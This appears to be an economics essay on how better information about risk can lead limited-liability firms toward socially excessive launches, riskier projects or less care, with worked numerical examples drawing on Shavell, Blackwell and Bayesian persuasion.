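# Does better information about risk make firms with limited liability take more risk?

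## Why would information help a firm and yet harm society?

Limited liability is a rule of company law that limits the owners' losses to what they have put into the firm. When a company owes more than it owns, its creditors and the people it has injured share whatever is left, and they cannot claim the shareholders' homes or savings. The rule helps companies raise money from many investors. It also means that when a firm causes large-scale harm, people outside the firm may bear most of the loss.

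Economists have long studied how limited liability affects the risks that firms choose. They have given less attention to what happens when such a firm learns more about a danger it could cause, for example from a clinical trial, an engineering survey or a test of an AI system. If a firm would pay for all the harm it caused and collect all the benefit, better information leads to better decisions for everyone. If it would pay for only part of the harm, information still helps it make better decisions for itself, but it leaves some of the victims' losses out of its calculations. The usual presumption that a better-informed firm is safer may therefore not hold.

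### The judgment-proof problem

Adam Smith connected limited liability with risk-taking in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that each partner in a private partnership answered for the firm's debts with his whole fortune, while each owner of a joint-stock company, the forerunner of the modern corporation, answered only to the extent of his share. He thought this limit on losses led many people to become "adventurers in joint stock companies" who would never have staked their fortunes in a partnership. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) quotes the remark and proves a general version of it. The paper treats limited liability as a fallback that a decision-maker can take once she sees how a project has turned out, so a result worth v to her counts as the larger of v and the fallback's value. Such a fallback always makes her less averse to risk,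 in the sense that she still prefers every gamble she preferred to a sure thing before, and may now accept others. The theorem takes her beliefs about the gambles as given, so it does not show how new information would affect her choices.

Smith was writing about debts, but accident victims, unlike lenders, never agreed to deal with the firm and could not charge it for the risk. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of their case. Later writers often treat it as the first formal statement, although Shavell credits part of the argument to *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers, 1983). Lawyers sometimes reserve "judgment-proof" for a person with no assets at all, but Shavell applies it to anyone who cannot pay the full amount a court awards. In his example, an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one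 that brings liability of $30,000.

An injurer who can't pay for all the harm he might cause may engage in a dangerous activity when he should stay out, and may spend too little on care once he has engaged in it. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it could never pay more than the $100 million. The strength of these distortions depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for every accident he causes, those with very few assets take no care, and care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, where he pays only if he fell short of proper care, the incentive to take care is stronger because proper care frees him from liability. Some injurers will therefore take proper care even though their assets are less than the harm. But a careful injurer pays nothing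 for the accidents that still happen, so even a rich one may engage in the activity too often. The calculations below assume strict liability.

An insured firm could pay for the harm it causes, but Shavell shows why a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses that he would otherwise leave to the victims. An injurer who cares only about average returns never buys such cover at a fair price, and one who dislikes risk buys it only if his assets exceed a certain level.

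Economists have disputed the conclusion about care. A much-cited analysis by Beard (1990) found that a judgment-proof firm may take as much care as society would want, or even more. Such a firm expects to lose everything in an accident, so it might have lost the money it spends on care anyway, and a dollar of care costs it less than a dollar. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) reply that the firm would pay its spare money out to shareholders as dividends instead of keeping it. Each dollar of care would then cost the shareholders a full dollar, which restores Shavell's result for firms financed wholly by shares.

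### Where the cap comes from

The liability cap, A, is the most that a firm can be made to pay after an accident. The firm's assets are the obvious source of a cap, and the firm has some control over them. Van ’t Veld and colleagues recount what happened when it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would in effect remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Refiners began to avoid owning oil until it reached their plants, and some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. Such companies held 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in US trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the Act cannot account for the whole rise, but the reports from 1990 leave little doubt that these refiners and shippers were trying to limit their liability.

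The same episode shows that a statute can also cap a firm's losses. Before 1990, the law limited what a spill would cost even a shipowner with ample assets. When Congress moved to lift that limit, the firms turned to thinly funded companies to cap their losses instead.

Courts cannot make a firm pay for some harms, however rich it is. Victims may be unable to show who injured them, the damage may appear decades later, or the loss may be spread so thinly that nobody sues. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists have used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof injurer" as synonyms. They propose to keep the two apart, since an injurer who escapes the courts differs from one who appears and cannot pay. A firm with few assets still pays for small accidents in full, whereas a firm that victims can trace only half the time expects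 to pay half of every loss, large or small. For a single harm of fixed size, though, a firm that looks only at averages treats the two situations alike, so a 50% chance of paying $1 billion is the same to it as a cap of $500 million.

An expected government rescue can have a similar effect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this "charity hazard" and lists it with judgment-proofness among the things that cap a firm's losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business, and has a professional interest in the case for insuring such risks.

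### Two cut-offs

Consider a firm that must decide whether to launch a product. Launching gives the firm a private benefit b and gives society a social benefit B, which includes the firm's own gain. Both leave out any harm. With probability q an accident follows and causes harm H, of which the firm pays A, a smaller amount. If the firm stays out, nobody gains or loses anything. The firm cares about its average return, so it launches when b is greater than qA. Society gains on average when B is greater than qH. Rearranged, the two conditions are:

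- the firm launches if q < b/A (the firm's cut-off);
- launching is good for society if q < B/H (society's cut-off).

Shavell states nearly the same pair of conditions in a note to his paper, but he includes the cost of care and uses a single benefit for both the injurer and society. To get the cut-offs from his conditions, we set the cost of care aside, divide through, and allow the two benefits to differ. Here b is a gain that victims cannot reach, such as a profit already paid out as dividends. If a court could seize the profit too, A includes it.

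The firm's cut-off is higher than society's when the firm pays a smaller share of the harm than it collects of the benefit (A/H < b/B). At risks between the two cut-offs, the firm launches even though society would be better off if it did not. If the firm collects the entire benefit, as in Shavell's model, any cap below the full harm creates such a range. If b is as large as A, the firm's cut-off reaches 1 and the firm launches whatever it believes about the danger.

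A firm can also be too cautious despite limited liability, as a vaccine maker would be if it collected a tenth of its product's benefit and could pay for half of the harm. And a firm that profits largely by taking customers from rivals may gain more than society does, so it can be too willing to launch even if it would pay for all the harm. Excessive risk-taking depends on whether the firm's share of the benefit exceeds its share of the harm, so a cap on liability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

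### What a signal is worth, and to whom

A signal is any observation whose result is more likely in some states of the world than in others. For example, weak bridges fail stress tests more often than sound ones. The firm starts with a probability of harm, m, and revises it after receiving a signal. The revised probability is its risk estimate, q. Before the signal arrives, the firm cannot know whether q will be higher or lower than m, but the average of the possible values of q, weighted by their probabilities, must equal m. If m is 0.4, a test might move the estimate to 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chances.

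David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a demanding definition of a better signal, taken from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every possible decision problem, a person can achieve with the first whatever she can achieve with the second. Blackwell compared this definition with a statistical condition, that someone who has the result of the first experiment could imitate the second by adding random noise. He proved that the statistical condition always implies the definition, and that the two are equivalent when there are only two states, such as accident and no accident. With two states, a better signal spreads the risk estimates further around the same average. For example, a test that gives a risk estimate of 0.1 or 0.7 with equal chances is more informative than one that gives 0.2 or 0.6. Many pairs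 of tests cannot be ranked this way, for instance when one is good at confirming danger and the other at confirming safety. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the analysis to experiments with infinitely many possible results.

Blackwell's theorem implies that free information never lowers a single decision-maker's expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof that I. J. Good published in 1967 and traces the idea through Leonard Savage to Frank Ramsey and to a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Someone who decides without the evidence must choose one act for every result it might have shown, while someone who looks first can choose the best act for each result and can still choose the same act every time. Her expected payoff therefore cannot fall, and it rises if some result would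 change her mind. The proof assumes that the evidence is free and that looking at it does not alter the danger. It also leaves out other people's reactions, such as a court awarding higher damages against a firm that knew of the danger.

The payoff in the theorem is the decision-maker's own. Suppose a firm with assets of $200 million could cause $1 billion of harm by launching a product, and the launch is worth $60 million to both the firm and society. (The first two figures are Shavell's, for his electric utility; the rest are invented.) The firm gains from launching if the risk of harm is below 0.3, while society gains only if it is below 0.06. The firm initially estimates the risk at 0.4 and can run a free test that is equally likely to change the estimate to 0.2 or 0.6.

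| What the firm knows | What it does | Firm's expected gain | Expected loss left with victims | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average risk, 0.4 | Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The test result | Launches at 0.2, stays out at 0.6 | $10m | $80m | −$70m |

At 0.2, the danger is half what the firm had feared but still more than three times the level that society should accept. Without the test, the firm would have stayed out because of its pessimism, and this would have protected people whose losses it would not have counted in full.

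Society's payoff from a launch splits into three parts:

B − qH = (b − qA) + (B − b) − q(H − A).

The first bracket is the firm's own payoff, and Blackwell's theorem guarantees that free information will not reduce its average value. The second bracket is the benefit to other people, and the last term is the harm the firm does not pay for. Nobody considers these two when choosing, so the theorem does not establish whether information makes them better or worse. The result depends heavily on what the firm would have done without the test. If it would have launched, the only change the test can cause is to make it hold back.

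Information can also harm society where no one's liability is limited. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers information about the future that reaches a whole community at once. People who do not yet know whose house will burn can insure one another. Once everyone knows, the owners of the safe houses have no reason to share the loss, so the community can no longer insure against it. This harm comes from the loss of a trade among people who all bear their own risks, whereas a firm with limited liability can do harm with information it keeps entirely to itself, because the costs of its decision fall partly on others.

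### Frequency, harm and welfare

The claim that information "makes firms take more risk" can mean that they choose the risky action more often, that expected harm rises, or that welfare (benefits minus harm) falls. All three happen in the example, where the chance of a launch rises from zero to one half, expected harm rises from zero to $100 million, and welfare falls from zero to minus $70 million.

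Expected harm and welfare can also rise together. If the same firm has a much more informative test, which moves its estimate of the risk to 0.02 or 0.78 with equal chance, it again launches half the time. Expected harm again rises, though only to $10 million. But welfare now rises by $20 million, because the benefits outweigh the added harm. The firm launches only when the risk is below society's cut-off as well as its own.

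Better information can also lead to more launches and less harm. Suppose the firm has a crude test that puts the risk at 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability, and replaces it with one that puts the risk at 0.1 with probability 0.6 and at 0.85 otherwise. The new test is more informative in Blackwell's sense. The chance of a launch rises from 50% to 60%, but expected harm falls from $125 million to $60 million because the firm now launches at a risk of 0.1 instead of 0.25. Welfare improves from minus $95 million to minus $24 million, though society is still worse off than if the firm had stayed out.

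## When does learning about a danger lead a firm to launch?

In the examples so far, the firm would have stayed out of the market if it had known only the average risk. A safety test can change that firm's plan only if the result is good, which may lead it to launch. If a firm already plans to launch, only a bad result can change its plan, by making it withdraw. When a firm accepts more risk than society should, its decision to withdraw is always good for society, but a launch prompted by a good result may still be too risky.

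### Launches and withdrawals

The firm launches when its risk estimate q is below b/A, and a launch benefits society when q is below B/H. If the firm's cut-off is higher than society's, the firm launches at some levels of risk where society does not benefit. Shavell (2005) again attributes this excessive activity to a lack of assets.

If the average risk m is below the firm's cut-off, the firm launches by default. A test changes what it does only when the new estimate reaches b/A, and the firm then withdraws. Each withdrawal costs society the benefit B and spares it the expected harm qH. On average, the test changes society's payoff by

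(chance of a withdrawal) × (H × average risk estimate among withdrawn products − B).

The firm withdraws only products whose estimates are at least b/A, which is more than B/H. The second bracket is therefore positive, and society gains from any test that ever causes a withdrawal.

If m is above the firm's cut-off, the firm holds back by default, and a test can only cause launches. The change in society's payoff is then

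(chance of a launch) × (B − H × average risk estimate among launched products).

Society loses overall when the average estimated risk of launched products exceeds society's cut-off, B/H. The firm launches only when the estimate is below its own cut-off, b/A, so it can still launch products with estimates between the two cut-offs. A few such launches don't necessarily make the test harmful. If B/H is 0.01 and the firm launches four products with an estimate of 0.001 for every one at 0.03, the average is 0.0068 and society gains overall.

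Both formulas are short derivations from the two cut-offs, not published theorems. They assume that the firm's estimates are right on average, so that 5% of the products it rates at a 5% risk cause harm. Estimates formed by Bayes' rule should have this property, as Kamenica (2019) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of research on how information changes decisions.

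Suppose b and B are both $10 million, A is $100 million and H is $1 billion. The firm's cut-off is then 0.1 and society's is 0.01. A hesitant firm has a test that will put the risk at either 0.05 or 0.19, with equal chance. Its estimate before the test is therefore 0.12, so it plans not to launch. An eager firm has a test that will put the risk at either 0.05 or 0.13, with equal chance. Its estimate before the test is 0.09, so it plans to launch.

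| Firm | Without the test | With the test | Firm's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant (average risk 0.12) | Holds back | Launches at 0.05 only | 0 → 2.5 | 0 → −20 |
| Eager (average risk 0.09) | Launches | Launches at 0.05 only | 1 → 2.5 | −80 → −20 |

With their tests, the two firms behave identically. Each launches half the time, at a risk of 0.05, and society loses 40 per launch, or 20 on average. The hesitant firm's test harms society only because the firm would not otherwise have launched, while the eager firm's test helps because that firm would otherwise have launched whatever the risk. In an industry with both kinds of firm, tests of this quality would benefit society overall unless hesitant firms outnumbered eager ones by more than three to one.

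Information can therefore do society more good when the firm pays for less of the harm. If the hesitant firm's cap were 70 instead of 100, its cut-off would be about 0.14 and it would launch at 0.12 without any test. Society would then lose 110 on average. With the test, the firm would withdraw at 0.19 and society's average loss would fall to 20. The lower cap still isn't desirable, because society does no better under it than under the higher cap when there is a test, and far worse when there isn't.

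### What sets the default

What a firm would do without further news often depends on whether its product is already on sale. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, divide a product's life into testing before launch and learning afterwards. After launch, the firm can only continue or withdraw. If it would continue without further news, and it tolerates more risk than society should, new evidence about the product cannot do harm. Before launch, while the firm is still holding back, evidence about the same danger could do harm by leading it to launch.

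The prospect of learning later can also lead a firm to launch when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the hesitant firm can get its test result only by selling the product for a tenth of its expected life. Suppose also that harm builds up evenly over time, as side effects might, and that the firm pays for only a tenth of it because victims can rarely prove the cause. The trial period costs the firm 0.2 on average. If the result is 0.05, the firm carries on and earns 4.5 over the rest of the product's life. If the result is 0.19, it withdraws. Its expected gain is 2.05, so it launches. Society loses 11 on average during the trial and another 18 afterwards, for a total of 29, compared with 20 if the firm could run the test before launch.

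This calculation depends on what caps the firm's liability. If the only limit were its assets, the firm would pay in full for the smaller harm done during the trial. That would cost it 11 on average instead of 0.2, so it would hold back.

A regulator can also set the default for products whose harm is unknown. In the model in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), the regulator can act only once a product is on the market. It may then leave a product of unknown harm on sale or try to ban it as a precaution. If such products stay on sale, proof of harm can only bring the firm a fine or a ban, but if the regulator bans them by default, evidence that a product's harm is tolerable can save it from the ban.

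Evidence can thus lead to sales that would not otherwise have happened, as it did for the hesitant firm. But in this model the regulator decides whether the product stays on the market, and counts the harm to consumers in full. Such a regulator would not let the hesitant firm launch at a risk of 0.05. The danger in the launch model arises because a firm that receives good news can launch without a regulator's approval.

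### How good does the test have to be?

Suppose the hesitant firm could run a perfect test to learn whether the product would cause harm. It would launch 88% of the time and never cause an accident. Society's expected gain is 0 with no test, −20 with the partial test and +8.8 with the perfect one. The firm's expected gain in the same three cases rises from 0 to 2.5 to 8.8, as Blackwell's theorem implies.

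The perfect test leads the firm to the decision society wants because the two disagree only about uncertain risks. Both favor a launch if harm is impossible and oppose one if harm is certain, since the firm would then lose more than it gained. When the risk is between 0.01 and 0.1, the firm wants to launch but society doesn't. The partial test can lower the firm's estimate of the risk into that range, but not below it.

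A simple family of tests shows how wide the harmful range can be. Suppose 12% of products like this one are dangerous, and the test detects some share of them without ever flagging a safe product. The firm abandons any product that fails and must decide whether to launch one that passes. A test with a higher detection rate is more informative in Blackwell's sense, because ignoring some of its warnings at random would reproduce a test with a lower rate.

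| Share of dangerous products detected | Risk estimate after a pass | Firm's response to a pass | Firm's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.109 | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.098 | Launches | 0.2 | −86.2 |
| 50% | 0.064 | Launches | 3.4 | −50.6 |
| 90% | 0.013 | Launches | 7.7 | −3.1 |
| 95% | 0.007 | Launches | 8.3 | +2.9 |
| 100% | 0 | Launches | 8.8 | +8.8 |

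A very weak test is harmless because the firm ignores it. Once the detection rate rises above about 18.5%, a pass reassures the firm enough to launch, and society's expected payoff drops abruptly from 0 to about −88. Further improvements help society because the firm catches more of the dangerous products before launching, but society is better off than with no test only when the detection rate exceeds about 92.6%. For example, raising the rate from 50% to 90% increases society's expected payoff by more than 47 but still leaves it below 0, the payoff with no test.

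The rate that society needs depends on the size of the harm. In this family of tests, society gains when the share of dangerous products that the test misses is below

B(1 − m) / (m(H − B)).

If H were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the test would have to catch about 99.93% of dangerous products to bring the risk below society's cut-off. The hesitant firm would still launch at any detection rate above 18.5%, because its liability would still be capped at 100. So when the harm is very large, nearly every test that persuades the firm to launch leaves the risk too high for society. This assumes that the firm would not have launched without the test and that the starting risk is 12%. If m were much lower, an ordinary test could bring the risk below society's cut-off, but the firm would probably have launched without it.

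More precise information can also do harm in the eager firm's case, once the firm has some information. The firm's first test raises society's expected payoff from −80 to −20, because the firm withdraws products when the estimate rises to 0.13. Suppose a second test on the withdrawn products moves the estimate from 0.13 to 0.09 or 0.17 with equal chance. The firm then launches the products at 0.09. Society loses an expected 80 on each of them, and its overall expected payoff falls to −40. A perfect test would have raised it to +9.1.

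The second test does harm because the first one changed what the firm would do without further evidence. After seeing an estimate of 0.13, the eager firm would not have launched, so more evidence could change its decision only by leading it to launch. If a firm would launch without any test, then neither a single test nor a whole series can leave things worse than no test would. But this doesn't guarantee that each test in the series will help.

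### Society's payoff as a graph

These results are easier to see on a graph, with the firm's risk estimate on the horizontal axis and society's expected payoff on the vertical axis. In the example, the payoff is 10 at zero risk and falls in a straight line, crossing zero at a risk of 0.01 and approaching −90 as the risk nears 0.1. At 0.1 the firm stops launching, so the payoff jumps to zero and stays there for all higher risks.

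We can find the value of a test with two possible results by marking the two resulting estimates on the graph and joining them with a straight line. The line's height at m is society's expected payoff with the test, and the graph's height at m is its payoff without the test. For the hesitant firm, the line runs from −40 at a risk of 0.05 to zero at 0.19. At 0.12, the line is at −20 and the graph is at zero, so the test lowers society's expected payoff by 20. For the eager firm, the line runs from −40 at 0.05 to zero at 0.13. At 0.09, the line is again at −20 but the graph is at −80, so the test raises society's expected payoff by 60.

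The graph also shows why the default matters. The eager firm starts on the downward slope. If that slope continued past 0.1, it would run far below zero. The graph never falls below this extended line, so no test can reduce society's payoff for this firm. The hesitant firm starts on the flat stretch at zero. If that stretch continued to the left, it would lie above the graph for every risk between 0.01 and 0.1, so a test that produces estimates in that range can reduce society's payoff.

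Economists have used this kind of graph to study persuasion. Kamenica traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. While working on arms control for the US government in the 1960s, they studied whether American conduct in a series of negotiations might reveal something about the country's arsenal. The method became widely used after Kamenica and Gentzkow applied it in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) to someone who can choose what another person will learn.

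In the leading example of "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a conviction, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially see a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must by law report everything he finds. Without an investigation, the judge acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows exactly how he designed it.

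The prosecutor succeeds because the judge would have acquitted without an investigation. Evidence of innocence therefore does him no harm, and evidence of guilt wins him convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a well-chosen investigation can produce any set of revised beliefs that averages out to the original one. The prosecutor chooses the investigation that most often raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50%.

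If someone who wants a launch can choose the hesitant firm's test, the firm is in the judge's position. Suppose a product team must report its results honestly to the board but decides which test to run. The team does best with a test that moves the board's estimate of the risk either to just below 0.1 or to 1. The board then launches about 97.8% of the time. This is the test from the earlier table at a detection rate just over 18.5%, and it leaves society about 88 worse off. The lower edge of the graph shows that no other test could do society more harm. The board gains almost nothing from the test, because each time it launches, it is nearly indifferent between launching and holding back.

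Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this kind of persuasion is limited if the judge can gather even a little more evidence after the prosecutor's case, because she would benefit from doing so and the prosecutor would have to allow for it. A board that can order its own follow-up test is similarly harder to steer. But it would still use a cut-off of 0.1, so the test would protect the firm's interests more reliably than society's.

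If society chose the test and the firm still decided whether to launch, society would want a perfect test. The highest straight line across society's graph runs from 10 at a risk of zero to 0 at a risk of 1, and only a perfect test achieves it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that someone who controls another person's information does best to reveal everything when his own payoff curves upwards as a function of that person's beliefs, and nothing when it curves downwards. Society's graph jumps at a risk of 0.1, so neither rule applies and the best test has to be read off the graph.

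A perfect test also makes both the firm and society better off than no test. *Persuasion and Welfare* (Doval and Smolin, 2021) gives general conditions under which some way of releasing information makes everyone in a varied population better off than releasing none. But that option may not be available to a firm, which usually has to work with whatever test its engineers can build and may be unable to learn for certain whether an accident will happen. If the hesitant firm's best available test could bring the estimated risk no lower than 0.03, every launch the test caused would cost society at least 20.

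### Firms that ignore the news and firms that are too cautious

A firm whose b exceeds A launches no matter what it learns. Society's graph is then a single straight line, and the average payoff is B − mH with or without a test. Henry and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the firm has no liability and earns the same profit whether its product is safe or harmful. Such a firm launches immediately, runs no tests and never withdraws. They think the assumption of equal profit is reasonable when customers cannot follow the technical evidence. Otherwise, bad news would cut sales, and even a firm with no liability might respond to it.

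A firm just short of this extreme withdraws only after very bad news. If b is 10 and A is 12, for example, the risk of harm must be at least 83%. Each withdrawal helps society a great deal, but an ordinary safety test will rarely cause one.

Wrong estimates can also change the result. Suppose a firm with the example's cut-off of 0.1 overestimates every risk tenfold. It launches only when the true risk is below 0.01, which is also society's cut-off. If better data corrected its estimates, it would launch at true risks of up to 0.1. If a firm underestimates risks instead, the products it launches after good news are even more dangerous than it thinks.

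All the results about defaults reverse if the firm is more cautious than is best for society, as a vaccine maker can be. Suppose a vaccine brings society a benefit of 100, of which its maker collects 10, and could cause harm of 1,000, of which the maker would pay 500. The maker expects to gain from launching only if the probability of harm is below 0.02, but society expects to gain if it is below 0.1. Suppose also that the probability is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.025. Without a test, the maker launches based on the average of 0.015, and society's expected gain is 85. With a test that reveals which probability is correct, the maker withdraws if it is 0.025. Society's expected gain falls to 47.5, while the maker's rises from 2.5 to 3.75.

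If the same maker had started with an average risk of 0.05, it would not have launched. A test that put the risk at 0.01 or 0.09 with equal chance would then lead it to launch half the time, and society would gain 45. An overcautious firm never launches when the risk is above society's cut-off, so its launches are always good for society, though its withdrawals may be bad.

| | Firm would launch without the test | Firm would hold back without the test |
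|---|---|---|
| Firm's cut-off above society's | Society cannot lose | Society loses if the average risk among launched products is above B/H |
| Firm's cut-off below society's | Society loses if the average risk among withdrawn products is below B/H | Society cannot lose |

When the two cut-offs are equal, the graph falls to zero at the shared cut-off without a jump and stays there. In both columns, every improvement in the firm's information therefore helps society or leaves it unaffected. Henry and colleagues find a matching condition for withdrawals in their model. A firm withdraws at the right time if its payoff is the same fraction of society's whether the product turns out to be good or bad. In the launch model, this is equivalent to A/H = b/B. If the only aim is to make a firm launch and withdraw at the right risks, one that collects a tenth of the benefit should therefore pay for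 a tenth of the harm. It would still have too little reason to pay for tests, and raising its cap would have other effects.

Henry and colleagues also find that, when a good product brings large benefits to people other than the firm, making the firm pay for all the harm leads it to launch too late and withdraw too early. They cite Garber (2013), who found that product liability led firms to withdraw the drug Bendectin in 1983 and several vaccines in the 1980s and 1990s. To tell whether these withdrawals left society worse off, one would also need to know how dangerous each product was and how much of its benefit went to the maker.

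## How can information worsen the choice of projects and of precautions?

A firm that has decided to go ahead must still choose which project to pursue and how much to spend on care. Information can change these choices even when it does not affect whether the firm operates. The effect depends on the firm's default, as it does for a launch, but also on whether the more dangerous project is more profitable and whether care does the most good where the danger is greatest.

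### A steady project and a gamble

Suppose a firm owes lenders 100 and can carry out one of two projects. The steady project returns 110 for certain. The gamble returns 50 or 150 with equal odds, which averages 100. If the firm can't tell the two apart, it picks one at random and its expected output is 105.

Now suppose a study shows the firm which project is which. The steady project leaves the owners 10 after they repay the debt. The gamble leaves them 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because under limited liability they don't have to cover the unpaid half of the debt. The gamble is worth 25 to them, so they choose it.

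| | Owners expect | Lenders expect | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm cannot tell the projects apart | 17.5 | 87.5 | 105 |
| Firm knows which is which | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Steady project for certain | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The study earns the owners 7.5 and costs the lenders 12.5. Society loses the difference of 5 because the money goes into the less productive project.

The numbers are invented, but the motive is well known. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, examined agency costs, which arise when a firm's owners and lenders have different interests. One source of these costs is risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier project because others bear part of its losses. Davis and Gondhi (2019), in *Learning in Financial Markets*, summarize the theory that managers who act for shareholders can raise the value of the shares by choosing some projects that lose money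 overall, because lenders bear most of the losses. Managers can do this deliberately only if they can recognize such a project, and in the example they learn to do so from the study.

The study does harm only if the firm owes more than 70, because the owners prefer the gamble only above that level. If the firm owed 60, the steady project would leave them 50 and the gamble 45, so an informed firm would choose the steady project and expected output would rise from 105 to 110.

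Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, developed a theory of why banks may turn borrowers away instead of charging them more. Their later paper, *Macro-economic Equilibrium and Credit Rationing*, summarizes the two reasons. Higher interest rates increase the proportion of risky borrowers among applicants, and they give each borrower a reason to use riskier techniques. The example reproduces the second effect. An informed firm asked to repay 70 has no reason to gamble, so the lender gets 70. If the lender asks for 80, the firm gambles and the lender gets 65 on average. A firm that could not tell the projects apart could not respond this way, so the lender would always do better by asking for more.

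Arnold and Riley (2009) later corrected part of the theory in *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model*. They showed that, contrary to the usual assumption, a lender's expected revenue in the model of who applies cannot simply rise to a peak and then fall as the interest rate goes up. The correction concerns the mix of applicants, so it does not affect the argument about risk-shifting.

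### Lenders can charge for the danger

Lenders often foresee risk-shifting. Suppose the firm's debt of 100 came from a loan of 87.5, which is what lenders can expect to recover from a firm that chooses at random. If they know that the firm will study the projects before choosing, they will expect it to gamble and will demand 125 for the same loan. They will get 125 half the time and 50 the other half, which is still 87.5 on average. The owners now expect 12.5 instead of 17.5, so the study costs them 5, the entire fall in expected output.

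Jensen and Meckling made a general version of this argument. According to *On Defining the Agency Costs of Debt*, they originally held that the owner-manager bears the agency costs of debt if bondholders have rational expectations. Barnea, Haugen and Senbet (1981) replied that the bondholders bear them, and Roberts and Viscione (1984) argued that bondholders bear only part of them.

Owners who expect to pay for risk-shifting have a reason to rule it out. In the example, they could promise in the loan contract to carry out the steady project. If the lenders could enforce the promise, they would ask for a repayment of only 87.5, and the owners would keep 22.5. The firm could not keep the promise without knowing which project was steady, so the study would now raise expected output from 105 to 110.

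Accident victims have no such contract. If the owners of a chemical plant discover a more profitable and more dangerous process, they keep the extra profit and the neighbors bear most of the extra risk. Unlike the neighbors, customers and workers deal with the firm, so they can insist on lower prices or higher wages, but only if they know about the danger.

### When the dangerous design is the profitable one

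A firm with capped liability still prefers fewer accidents if everything else is equal. Suppose it will sell one of two designs, each worth 20 to both the firm and society before any harm. One has an accident risk of 0.01 and the other 0.05. An accident causes harm of 1,000, of which the firm pays 100. If the firm cannot tell the designs apart, it is equally likely to choose either, so expected harm is 30 and society's expected loss is 10. If it can, it chooses the safer design because its expected liability is 4 lower. Expected harm is then 10, and society's expected gain is 10.

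Suppose the more dangerous design is worth 25, perhaps because it is faster. The firm expects to make 19 from the safer design and 20 from the more dangerous one, so if it knows which is which, it chooses the more dangerous one. Society's expected loss then grows from 7.5 to 25, although the safer design would have given society an expected gain of 10.

The firm chooses the more dangerous design when the extra profit exceeds A times the extra risk, which is 4 here. Society gains from that choice only when the extra benefit exceeds H times the extra risk, which is 40. If the extra profit lies between 4 and 40, a firm that had been choosing at random does more harm once it knows the facts.

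Firms often know what their designs will earn and are unsure only about the dangers. In that case their default is no longer random. A firm that already favors the more profitable design will give it up only if news about the danger outweighs the extra profit. If the news is bad enough to persuade a firm that pays a tenth of the harm, the switch is certainly good for society. (This assumes that the extra profit is also the extra benefit to society.)

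Information can worsen the choice of project when a firm has been avoiding the more profitable design because of its risk. Suppose the firm believes that the design worth 25 is riskier than the one worth 20 by 0.06. It expects to pay 6 more in liability for 5 more in profit, so it chooses the safer design. A test then shows that the difference in risk is either 0.04 or 0.08, with equal odds. If it is 0.04, the firm switches to the riskier design, which adds 5 in benefit to society and 40 in expected harm. The test therefore leaves society worse off by 17.5 on average.

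### Care that the firm drops

Information can also lead a firm to stop taking a precaution. Suppose a firm sells equal numbers of two types of product that look alike. An inspection costs 3 per item. It catches most faults in the ordinary type, reducing the accident risk from 0.06 to 0.01. The dangerous type has more faults that an inspector cannot see, so inspection reduces its risk only from 0.08 to 0.06. The firm is again strictly liable and pays 100 of the 1,000 in harm.

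Without knowing the types, the firm expects an inspection to reduce the risk by 0.035. This is worth 3.5 to the firm, more than the inspection's cost of 3, so it inspects everything. Once it can recognize the types, it knows that an inspection saves it 5 on an ordinary item but only 2 on a dangerous one, so it stops inspecting the dangerous type. Averaged over both types, it spends 1.5 less per item on inspections, but expected harm rises by 10 per item. Society loses 8.5 per item, while the firm gains 0.5.

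The firm inspects an item when inspection reduces the risk by more than 0.03, but inspection benefits society whenever the reduction exceeds 0.003. Any inspection the firm adds is therefore good for society, while dropping one may do harm. Suppose inspection would reduce the risk by 0.04 for half the items and by 0.01 for the rest. The average reduction would be 0.025, so a firm that couldn't tell the items apart would inspect none of them. If it could, it would inspect those with the larger reduction, and society would gain 18.5 per item.

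A firm can often adjust its spending on care gradually instead of choosing all or nothing. The effect of information then depends on how quickly additional care reduces the risk. Suppose a product has an accident risk d without care, and spending x reduces this to d × e^(−x), so that each unit of spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The firm spends until the last unit saves it one unit in expected liability. If its liability is capped at 100, it stops when the accident risk is 0.01, however dangerous the product was at the start.

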